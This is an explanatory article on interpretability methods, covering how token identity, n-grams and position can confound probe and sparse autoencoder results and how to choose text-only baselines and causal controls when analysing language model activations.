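# Controlling for Token Identity, N-grams and Position When Analysing Language Model Activations

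## How simple properties of the text can look like learned features

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to compute a probability for every possible next word. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate numbers, called activations, for signs of what the model has learned, such as whether it tracks the subject of a sentence or the language of the text. Some of what they find instead reflects simple properties of the text that a short script could compute without the model, including which word is at a given position, which words come just before it, and how far into the text it is. Statisticians call these properties confounds because they vary together with the features researchers are looking for and can be mistaken for them. Controlling for confounds means measuring how much of a result they explain on their own, then removing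 their effect or holding them constant, so that what remains can count as evidence about the model.

### What an activation contains

Language models process text as tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. In Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of study, the word "intimidation" begins with the token "intim". The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of token types, and one type can occur many times in a text. For example, "the" is a single type no matter how often it appears.

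For every token type the model stores one vector, the embedding, and the computation starts by looking these vectors up. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they received and leave the old content in place. If $e(w_t)$ is the embedding of the token $w$ at position $t$, and $u_t^{(l)}$ is everything that layer $l$ adds there, then the vector after $L$ layers is

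$$x_t^{(L)} = e(w_t) + u_t^{(1)} + \dots + u_t^{(L)}.$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. In most work on this subject, an activation is the value of the residual stream for one token after one layer.

The current token is easy to read at any depth because its embedding is the first term in the sum, and it stays there unless later layers happen to cancel it. The token usually stays readable even if the later terms are much longer than the embedding. Pythia-6.9B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and in so many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and the layers have added a vector ten times as long in an unrelated direction. Along the embedding's direction, the embedding contributes 1 and the added vector typically contributes only about 0.16, positive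 or negative. Across a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens, the largest such chance contribution would be about 0.7, so a simple linear readout would usually pick the right token.

The assumption that directions are unrelated suits a network with random weights. In a trained network, a layer may learn to remove the embedding or to add more information about the current token. The architecture makes the token easy to preserve, but doesn't guarantee that every trained model will preserve it.

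### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool for reading an activation is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from it. A linear probe learns a weight vector $a$ and an offset $b$ and computes the score $a \cdot x + b$. By the sum above, that score contains the term $a \cdot e(w_t)$, which is the same wherever the token type occurs. In a probe for French text, this term alone can make the probe fairly accurate, because tokens such as "dans" and "avec" are rare outside French. High accuracy therefore does not show that the model represents the language of the passage. The obvious first comparison is to run the same probe on the bare embeddings.

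A probe needs a property that someone has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used at the AI company Anthropic, an encoder first computes a strength for each dictionary entry $i$,

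$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder then adds up the entries' directions $d_i$ in those proportions to give the reconstruction $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. The entries go by the name of latents, and a latent "fires" on a token when its strength there is above zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error while a penalty on the strengths keeps most of them at zero. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest strengths. When the passages on which a latent fires have something evident in common, researchers read the latent as a candidate feature of the model.

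Explained variance is the usual measure of how good the reconstruction is:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. Always returning the mean scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1; if the activations lie at a total squared distance of 200 from their mean and the errors sum to 50, the score is 0.75. Nothing in this measure, or in the training objective, favours what the model has learned over what the text supplies. An SAE gains from any direction that recurs across many activations, and the embedding of a common token recurs every time the token does.

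### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues recognised that activations reflect both the data and what the model does to the data, and that an SAE mixes the two. To separate them, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer, which had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons. This preserved each matrix's distribution of values but destroyed its structure. An SAE trained on the shuffled model's activations still produced many latents that fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could find no interpretation of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

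That conclusion came from people looking through the latents of one very small model. An SAE on a larger model can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers usually have another language model write an explanation for each one. A score then measures how well the explanation fits. That score may not reflect a difference that was plain to human readers.

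Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. For each size they compared five versions of the network:

- the ordinary trained model;
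- a re-randomized model, in which Gaussian noise replaced every weight, embeddings included, with the mean and variance of the trained matrix it replaced;
- a second re-randomized model, which kept the trained embedding matrix (and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into predictions) and had noise everywhere else;
- "step 0", the Pythia checkpoint from before the first training update;
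- a control with the trained weights, in which each occurrence of a token received a fresh vector of Gaussian noise in place of its embedding.

In the control, two occurrences of "the" in one sentence get unrelated input vectors. In the other four versions, a token type gets the same input vector every time, even where that vector is random.

They trained a separate TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer they studied, which was every layer in the smallest models and every fourth layer in Pythia-6.9B. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of text for training language models. Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension, or 262,144 in Pythia-6.9B, and 32 of them could be active at once.

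The main measure was the "fuzzing" score. For each SAE, Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passages on which a latent fires strongly, and the model wrote an explanation of the latent, such as "The color 'black' often describing or modifying a noun or a product". They then gave the same model the explanation and a set of passages with certain tokens marked by special characters. In some passages the latent was active on the marked tokens and in others it was not, and the model had to judge which markings were correct. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

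The trained and random networks scored much closer to each other than to the control, and the scores of all versions except the control rose with model size. Heap and colleagues plot the averages and also print individual results for two randomly sampled latents at each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B. Over those sixteen latents, the mean score is 0.85 for the trained model, between 0.84 and 0.87 for the three random ones, and 0.49 for the control. With so few latents, the differences between the trained and random models aren't meaningful, but their distance from the control is.

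The random networks get their scores from latents that fire on particular words or symbols, because a short list of those words or symbols predicts very well where such a latent will fire. In the version that kept only the trained embeddings, one latent at layer 28 fires on the ampersand, and its explanation scores a perfect 1.000. In the version with no trained weights, a latent at layer 24 fires on "vegetables" and scores 0.960. Some latents fire on unrelated words, such as one that fires on "audio" and "laid". Its explanation does little more than name the two words, and it scores 0.978.

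The comparison with the control isolates the cause fairly well. The control keeps the trained layers but scores at chance. The fully re-randomized network has no trained weights, yet it scores as well as the trained model because each token type has a consistent vector for the SAE to find. A consistent vector is therefore enough to produce latents that look interpretable. The control's failure is weaker evidence about the trained layers themselves, because their input was noise unlike anything in training.

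Heap and colleagues show why random layers need not scramble the embeddings beyond recovery. Suppose an activation is a sparse mixture, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$, which is again a sparse mixture of the same $z$ along new directions. An SAE can be trained to look for the new directions just as it would for the old ones. This argument doesn't cover the nonlinear parts of a network, but in toy experiments the outputs of a random MLP were, if anything, easier to reconstruct sparsely than its inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The paper does not settle whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure already in the text or add some of their own.

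The pattern held when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents per dimension from 16 to 128 on Pythia-160M, and when they trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two of the models, so weak SAEs probably don't explain the result. A more telling check used a deliberately poor SAE on Pythia-1B, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. Its explained variance was clearly lower, but its fuzzing scores hardly changed. The fuzzing score is therefore a poor guide both to the quality of the SAE and to whether the underlying network has learned anything. Explained variance is little better at showing whether the network has learned anything, since its values for the random networks are much closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

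### Token-distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' latents were simpler, and looked for a way to measure this. They took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, summed its activation for each token type, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. If $p_v$ is the share of the total that falls on token type $v$, the entropy is $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$. For example, a latent that fires only on "hand" and "foot", with a total activation of 30 on the first and 10 on the second, has shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.81 bits, using base-2 logarithms. An even split would give 1 bit, and a latent that fires only on "hand" would give 0.

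The printed values must be on some other, compressed scale, because they stay below 0.74 even for latents that fire on a different word in almost every passage. Comparisons between versions are still sound. Averages over the same printed latents of Pythia-6.9B look like this:

| Version | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
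| Re-randomized, embeddings included | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each cell is based on six or eight latents, but the plots in the paper show the same pattern across the whole sample. Entropy rises with depth in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent things that no single word expresses. It stays low at every depth in the random networks. The later layers of the trained model also have lower fuzzing scores, probably because a latent that responds to many different words is harder to describe than one that responds to "vegetables". By the usual interpretation of the score, the random networks would be more interpretable than the trained model.

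High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is an abstract feature, since the control's latents have high entropy at every layer and are meaningless. Entropy has to be considered together with the explanation score. Heap and colleagues plotted the two against each other and found a steady trade-off in the random networks, where explanations scored worse as latents covered more token types. Some latents in the trained model combined high entropy with a high score. One at layer 20, with an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900, fires on the opening pieces of surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman. The printed latents of the random networks include nothing comparable. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs on trained models find only token identity. They argue that a high mean score is not sufficient evidence of learned features, and they want researchers to routinely report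 the same score for a randomized network.

Many latents of trained models fire on a single token type and so have low entropy, but some of these depend heavily on context. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues counted more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts. A latent in a smaller dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words like "denominator". Its entropy would be similar to that of a latent that fires on every "the" in the corpus, although the first requires the model to recognise the kind of text it is processing and the second requires only the embedding. Entropy can't separate them because the distribution over token types includes only the tokens on which a latent fires, and omits occurrences of the same words on which it doesn't.

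## Deciding which input statistics are confounds for a given claim

Whether an input statistic is a confound depends on the claim being tested, so researchers have to state their claim before they choose what to subtract. Suppose a researcher claims that a latent is a feature for mathematical prose, but it fires on every "the". Token identity is a confound for that claim. It would not be a confound for the claim that the layer carries the current token, because that claim is about token identity.

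Calling a correlation "spurious" doesn't settle whether it is a confound, because people use the word in two ways, which *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes. In the first, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because a dataset is considered too easy if single words give the labels away. In the second, which comes from causal inference, a correlation is spurious only when no direct causal link explains it. The word "not" is a spurious clue to a negative review in the first sense but a legitimate one in the second, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its sentiment. The causal sense is more helpful here because it makes researchers ask how the word and the label came to occur together.

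### Three claims about an activation

The weakest claim is that a property is decodable from layer $L$, meaning that a probe on that layer's activations predicts the property in new texts. The property still counts as decodable if the probe succeeds because the activation contains the token and the token determines the property. However, researchers must rule out scores that have little to do with the property, which can occur when a probe memorises its training words or when the training and test texts are similar. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) measured this similarity for grammaticality probes on a 40-by-40 grid of datasets. Accuracy correlated with word overlap and similar sentence lengths at some positions in the sentence, but it stayed well above chance after a regression accounted for them.

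Researchers usually claim more than decodability. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four published analyses with static word vectors in place of the language model's activations. A static vector is computed from the words a word tends to occur with, and is the same in every context. One analysis used 39,585 places from a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had taken the decodability of coordinates and dates as evidence that models go beyond superficial statistics. The average of the static vectors for the words in a place's name explained 50–59% of the variance in its coordinates, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 explained up to 91%. These results are consistent with the claim that coordinates are decodable from Llama-2, but they weaken the claim that the model contains something like a map, because the transformers' advantage over static vectors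 lay mostly in assigning places to the right country and much less in ordering them within it.

A different claim is that layer $L$ adds something the embedding lacks. Testing it requires a comparison that controls for everything the embedding contains. Subtracting the embedding's probe score from the layer's score does this badly, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Conditional probing*. Suppose the word alone settles the part of speech for 90 tokens in 100, and a layer encodes the part of speech only for the other 10. The probe on the embedding gets at least 90 right, while the probe on the layer gets 10 right and has to guess the rest. The difference is heavily negative, although the layer contains exactly what the embedding lacks. Their remedy, conditional probing, compares a probe that receives both vectors with a probe that receives only the embedding. Using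 it, they found that part-of-speech information beyond the embedding lasts into deeper layers of RoBERTa than subtraction had suggested.

The embedding at a single position can also be too weak a baseline. Barenholtz found that Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names in the data into several tokens, typically three. Researchers usually probe the last token of a name, where the layer-zero vector is the embedding of that token alone. A probe on a later layer could beat this baseline just because the layer combines information from the name's earlier tokens.

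The most demanding claim is that a latent represents a concept rather than a word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a latent that represents reasoning. It must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text, stay silent on other text that contains phrases like "therefore", and keep firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words. A correlation between the latent and reasoning text can support only the first condition. Testing the second requires text that contains the words without the reasoning, and testing the third requires reasoning expressed without those words.

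*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) pairs sentences in which the same word has different senses ("bank" for money and for a river) and sentences in which different words share a sense. It then measures how much the MLP activations at the target word overlap within each pair. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In SAEs for GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, 18–36% of the latents active on words with two senses responded about equally to both.

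That range probably overstates the number of word detectors. One of their examples, a GPT-2 latent, responds equally to the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes lexical form, but a latent that fires this often can't be tracking any one word, and it would pass a test of whether it responds equally to two senses whatever it encodes.

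### Good and bad controls

Economists and epidemiologists have argued for decades about which variables to hold constant. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, reduce the question to small diagrams in which an arrow means "causes". They warn against the impression, common among people trained in regression, that more controls are always better. If a researcher studies the effect of $X$ on $Y$ and considers controlling for $Z$, three patterns matter:

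- In a fork, $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, a common cause makes $X$ and $Y$ vary together. Controlling for $Z$ removes the false association, so $Z$ is a good control.
- In a chain, $X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, the effect travels through $Z$. Controlling for $Z$ blocks the effect that the researcher wanted to measure, an error known as overcontrol.
- In a collider, $X \rightarrow Z \leftarrow Y$, both variables affect $Z$. Controlling for $Z$, or selecting cases by it, creates an association that wasn't there before.

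The collider is the least intuitive. Cinelli and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the relation reverses. Smoking, birth defects and malnutrition all lower birth weight, so a light baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be light for some other reason, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

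The rule is to block every non-causal path between $X$ and $Y$ and leave the causal paths open. Forks and chains can produce identical correlations, so a researcher can't distinguish them using the activations alone. The researcher also has to know how the texts and labels were produced and how the network computes.

### Four roles of token identity

Token identity can act as a nuisance that links the label to the activation:

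label ← source of the texts → word → activation

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of film reviews collected from a search engine that returns positive reviews for famous films. The word "Titanic" is then correlated with positive sentiment, and a sentiment probe can score well by detecting the title. Removing the word's contribution is right because the confounding path runs through the word, so removing it closes the path even if nobody has recorded where the reviews came from.

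Joshi and colleagues give a test for this role, the probability of necessity. Take a text that contains word $x$ and has label $y$, and ask how likely the label would be to change if another fitting word replaced $x$:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{X \neq x} \neq y \,\big|\, X = x,\; Y = y\big),$$

where $Y_{X \neq x}$ is the label after the replacement. For "Titanic" in a review this is about zero. They also tried removal on RoBERTa-large. They planted "!!" in a dataset of sentence pairs, trained the model on a balanced version to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, and then erased the directions that revealed the "!!". Accuracy on the task hardly changed.

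Nuisance words are often hard to spot. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) examined probes that identify relations between things. For the relation "crosses", the probes drew some of their evidence from the word "bridge", which often accompanies the relation without stating it. Such cues contributed to the probes' decisions but didn't dominate them.

A word can also be part of the concept:

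word → part of speech, and word → activation

Token identity is part of what a part-of-speech label means, since "the" is a determiner because it is the word "the". Removing token identity is therefore harmful if the claim concerns part of speech as a whole, even though the causal diagram looks like a fork, with arrows from the word to both the label and the activations. The control leaves only the part of speech of ambiguous words such as "walk", which is a fair measure of how well a model resolves ambiguity but a poor measure of what it represents about grammar.

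Controlling for an input statistic can also remove the concept being studied. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's lexeme (the base form, "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense). As a control, they gave every word form a random label and subtracted the accuracy of the same probe trained on those labels. In English, linear probes found the lexeme in early layers with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but the difference from the control was near zero at every depth. Li and Subramani infer that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy, but the word form nearly determines the lexeme, so subtracting the ability to recognise word forms was bound to leave almost nothing. Inflection kept a difference of 0.4 to 0.6, probably because many words share each category and a probe can exploit regularities that random labels lack.

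In another role, the word is an input from which the model computes the feature:

word → early layers → feature ← other words

The word "not" helps determine whether a review is negative, but the model has to combine it with "good" or "bad". Removing "not" is harmful because it also removes the feature. Joshi and colleagues found the same problem with lexical overlap, the share of words in one sentence that also occur in the other, which a model needs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. When they erased overlap from RoBERTa-large, accuracy on the hardest group of examples dropped sharply at about the point where overlap became hard to decode. How much of the feature a subtraction destroys depends on how closely the feature follows the token across the texts. The later section on testing controls gives a variance calculation for this loss.

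This is the overcontrol error, with the same exception as in causal inference. Holding the word fixed is correct if the question is only what the context contributes for that word. Comparing "not bad" with "not good" does that without removing anything from the activation.

Finally, the association can come from the way a researcher selected the texts:

word → text enters the dataset ← concept

Studies of reasoning latents usually compare step-by-step solutions with direct answers and keep the latents that differ most between them. Step-by-step solutions often contain words like "wait", "but" and "let". Suppose "wait" occurs in 900 of 1,000 solutions and in none of 1,000 direct answers. A latent that detects only "wait" then sorts 1,900 of the 2,000 texts correctly. Subtracting the vector for "wait" doesn't fix this, because the two sets of texts still differ in other phrasing. Checking the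 latent would also require texts that contain "wait" but no reasoning, and the dataset has none.

Ma and colleagues inserted a few of a latent's most strongly activating tokens into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the candidate reasoning latents fired on the result. For the other latents, a language model wrote counterexamples, and none of these latents met all three of the study's conditions. Inserting tokens makes odd sentences, and a latent that fires on them might also respond to reasoning, but the experiment shows that reasoning isn't required for those latents to fire.

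They also offer a reason why SAEs would favour such words. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning is $h = a v_1 + b g$, where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait" and $g$ is a random vector of expected squared length 1, spread over $k-1$ other directions for the many ways of phrasing the reasoning. With a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$, the cue comes through with strength $a - \lambda/2$. The expected squared strength of everything else is at most

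$$b^2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps 0.9 of its strength. The rest starts with a squared length of 1 and keeps at most 0.48 of that if spread over 100 directions, or at most 0.003 if spread over 900. The derivation assumes a fixed dictionary of perpendicular directions, so a trained SAE could do better by learning a direction for each common kind of reasoning. Ma and colleagues use the derivation to motivate their experiments and don't present it as a description of SAE training.

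Position and length can also be either part of the concept or a confound. Position is part of the concept for a latent that marks the start of a document, while length is a confound for a sentiment probe if the negative reviews in its training data happen to be longer.

### One-hot identity and the trained embedding

Researchers often say they "removed token identity" when they subtracted something else. One-hot identity is a vector $o(w)$ as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the entry for the current token and 0 elsewhere. Anyone with the tokenizer can compute it from the text, so it is a property of the text. The embedding is $e(w) = E^\top o(w)$, where the matrix $E$ has one row per token type and all its values are learned in training. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, describe the embedding as a "learned lookup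 table".

Token embeddings can already contain structure that a model uses for arithmetic. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, on which it reached 99.74% accuracy. In several pretrained models, the embeddings of number tokens contain strong periodic components with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so even numbers, for example, share a component. GPT-2-XL uses components of this kind to work out whether an answer is even or odd. The same network trained on addition from scratch didn't develop them and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy with pretrained embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic structure is universal, but that a geometry linear probes can separate appears only with certain data, architectures, tokenizers and optimizers.

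If the claim is that a model has learned which numbers are even, the token embeddings may contain evidence for it. A lookup table on one-hot token identity can store the right answer for each number token in its training set, but it has no entry for numbers outside that set. A probe on the embeddings may classify those numbers correctly, which would be evidence of learning. Subtracting the embeddings before looking for parity removes that evidence, so it makes sense only if the claim is about what later layers add.

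The same problem arises when a regression predicts activations from one-hot token identity alone. The best prediction for each token type $v$ is the average activation $\mu_v$ over all its occurrences at layer $L$. Although the input depends only on the text, $\mu_v$ contains the embedding and everything the layers add to that token regardless of context, so subtracting it removes whatever the model has learned about the word on average. One-hot identity is a pure text baseline only when it predicts the label without using activations.

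It is harder to separate what a layer adds from what it inherits from the embedding. Ait Hou and Hwa tried this with a ratio. Its numerator is the overlap from a shared word minus the overlap from a shared meaning, and its denominator is the difference in overlap between sharing both and sharing neither. Under their rule, if the ratio is higher in the MLP layers than in the raw embeddings, the effect of the word isn't simply inherited. They report ratios of 0.71 to 0.88 for the embeddings, and ratios that fall from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2. They conclude that the effect is not merely inherited, but these figures don't support that by their own rule.

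The embedding is also an unreliable stand-in for the token's contribution deeper in the network. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the current token at each layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, reached its lowest point around the middle, and partly recovered before falling again near the end. The network may therefore have rewritten the embedding by the middle layers, in which case subtracting the original would leave the rewritten form in place.

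The following table sorts the input statistics by claim.

| Claim | Remove or hold constant | Leave in |
|---|---|---|
| A property is decodable from layer $L$ | Words that accompany the label only because of the texts' source; similar length and vocabulary in training and test texts; memorised training words | Token identity where it helps to define the property; the trained embedding; everything the layers add |
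| Layer $L$ adds something the embedding lacks | The trained embeddings of all the tokens in the word or name, including those before the last | What the layers add, including what they add to a token regardless of context |
| A latent stands for a concept and not for a word | Words, nearby phrases, position and length that accompany the concept, by means of texts that contain one without the other | Words that are part of the concept or that the model needs to compute it; learned structure in the embedding |

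## Measuring what the text alone achieves and reporting the gain

After deciding which input statistics confound a claim, a researcher can control for them most directly by training a second classifier on those statistics alone and comparing its score with the probe's. This second classifier is the baseline, and the gain is the probe's score minus the baseline's.

A probe's gain over a text baseline shows that the property is easier to read from the activations than by the baseline method. It does not show that the activations hold information the text lacks, because the model computes its activations from the text. A classifier with unlimited capacity and training data could work out from the text anything that a probe can read from the activations. Any real baseline is a limited method, such as counting words, and the claim is only as strong as that method.

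### The running example: reasoning operations

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, asked whether activations reflect the kind of step a model is taking while it solves a problem. They generated solutions to mathematics and science questions with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, and kept the correct ones. GPT-5 divided each solution into spans and gave each span one of eight labels, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic or stating the final answer. The researchers shortened spans longer than 50 tokens to a 50-token window around the point where the model was least certain of its next token. GPT-5's label matched the human annotators' majority label in 64 of the 84 spans they checked (76%).

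The probe averages the activations over the window, scales the average to length 1 and reduces it to 128 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Linear discriminant analysis then uses the labels to find the seven directions that best separate the eight operations. In that space, each operation's direction runs from the average of all other training spans to the average of that operation's spans, and a new span's score is its projection onto that direction. The probe was fitted on at most 300 training spans per operation and tested on at most 60.

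They give two scores for each comparison. The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which Heap and colleagues also used for their fuzzing scores. The AUPRC is precision (the share of flagged spans that have the label) averaged over every level of recall (the share of labelled spans that the probe flags). Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, while its AUPRC equals the share of spans that have the label, which is 0.125 for eight equally common operations. For Qwen3-8B, the activations scored an AUROC of 0.937 and an AUPRC of 0.742.

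### Baselines from weakest to strongest

The majority-class baseline always predicts the most common label. Beating it shows only that label frequency alone doesn't explain the score, but the comparison still matters when labels are unbalanced. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Speaking was right at about 13% of decision points, so a classifier that always recommends silence is about 87% accurate, and the paper used AUROC for this reason. The theoretical chance level can also be too low a baseline. When the study probed for which of five types of contribution a conversation needed, guessing should have scored 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29.

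Chance is a poor baseline for a probe even with balanced labels, because comparing with chance credits the model with accuracy that the wording alone could provide. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, used 1,128 questions with labels from Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational tasks into six levels from remembering facts to creating something. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, but probes on the earliest layers of four models were already far more accurate. In one 36-layer model, accuracy reached 90% at layer 2. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute the accuracy in the earliest layers to lexical cues.

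**Position only.** Jeong and colleagues divided each solution into 50 equal intervals, recorded which intervals a span occupies as a vector of zeros and ones, and trained a logistic regression on it. This scored 0.718/0.279 for Qwen3-8B, well above chance, because solutions tend to restate the problem at the start and give the answer at the end. If a probe beats this baseline, the order of steps alone can't explain its score. The baseline has an advantage over the probe because relative position depends on the length of the finished solution, which the model hasn't written yet when it computes the activations.

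**A label lookup table.** When each token has its own label, as in part-of-speech tagging, a table can store how often each token type had each label in the training texts. If type $v$ occurred $n_v$ times, $n_{v,y}$ of them with label $y$, and $p(y)$ is that label's overall share, the table predicts

$$p(y \mid v) = \frac{n_{v,y} + \alpha\, p(y)}{n_v + \alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ pulls rare types towards the overall shares. Suppose "walk" occurs three times, always as a verb, and verbs make up 20% of all tokens. With $\alpha = 2$, the table gives "verb" a probability of 3.4/5, or 0.68. Beating the table on types it contains shows that the probe uses something besides the identity of the current token. On types missing from the table, a probe may win simply because similar words have similar embeddings, so researchers should report the two groups separately.

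The same idea applies to explanations of single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and predict each neuron's activations from its explanation. They scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations, and compared it with a table of the neuron's average activation for each token type. Suppose a neuron has activation 8 on "bank" when the word refers to money and 0 otherwise, and "bank" makes up 2% of tokens, half of them about money. The table predicts 4 for every "bank", and its predictions have a correlation of 0.70 with the real activations. An explanation that also scores 0.70 therefore predicts the neuron's activations no better than the word alone does.

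**A probe on layer zero.** Here the researcher trains the same probe on token embeddings. If the probe averages over a span of $n$ tokens, its score is

$$a \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(w_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a \cdot e(w_i),$$

which is a word-counting classifier that gives type $v$ the weight $a \cdot e(v)$. Beating it shows that the later layers make the property easier to read than the embeddings do.

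A useful layer-zero baseline for a probe on a prompt's final token has to average the embeddings over the whole request. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, probed the final token of each prompt to find out what kind of external help a user's request needs. The chat template, the fixed wrapping around each request, ends every prompt with the same token, so the layer-zero vector at that position is the same for every request. A probe could beat a baseline built on that vector using only information about the words in the request.

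**Bag-of-words and TF-IDF.** A bag-of-words classifier uses the count of each word in a text and ignores word order. TF-IDF multiplies each count by a weight such as $\log(N/\mathrm{df}_v)$, where $\mathrm{df}_v$ is the number of texts, out of $N$, that contain word $v$. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word found in 10 of them has a weight of 4.6, and one found in 900 has a weight of 0.1. Unlike the layer-zero probe, a logistic regression on these counts can give each word any weight, but it learns nothing about words absent from the training data.

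Jeong and colleagues trained both versions and reported the better one, which scored 0.849/0.549 for Qwen3-8B. The words in the span therefore account for four fifths of the probe's margin above an AUROC of 0.5. For one operation, breaking a problem into parts, the text classifier's AUPRC was slightly higher than the probe's, because solutions use stock phrases for that step.

The comparison also favours the activations, because the text classifier received only the span, while a model's activations depend on everything before it as well. The gain could come partly from words just before the span, or from combining words with position. A fairer baseline would receive the span, the preceding text and the position.

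**N-grams.** Word pairs let a classifier distinguish "not good" from "good", and runs of characters pick up word endings, digits and punctuation. Choo and colleagues used single words and word pairs in one baseline and added runs of three to five characters in another. Their task sorts requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. On 920 test requests, the baseline with character runs got all three answers right 85.98% of the time, compared with 83.26% for the one without. A probe that beats these baselines uses more than short pieces of text.

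**Sentence embeddings.** Choo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the output of E5, a model that turns a text into a single vector, and it got 84.13% right. E5 is itself a trained language model, so its score doesn't strictly measure input statistics. If a probe beats E5, that suggests the probed model makes the property more accessible than a general-purpose text encoder does, but a probe that scores below E5 doesn't necessarily rely on confounds. E5 scored below the n-gram classifier, so the order of baselines from weakest to strongest is only a rule of thumb, and researchers need to run several and compare the probe with the best.

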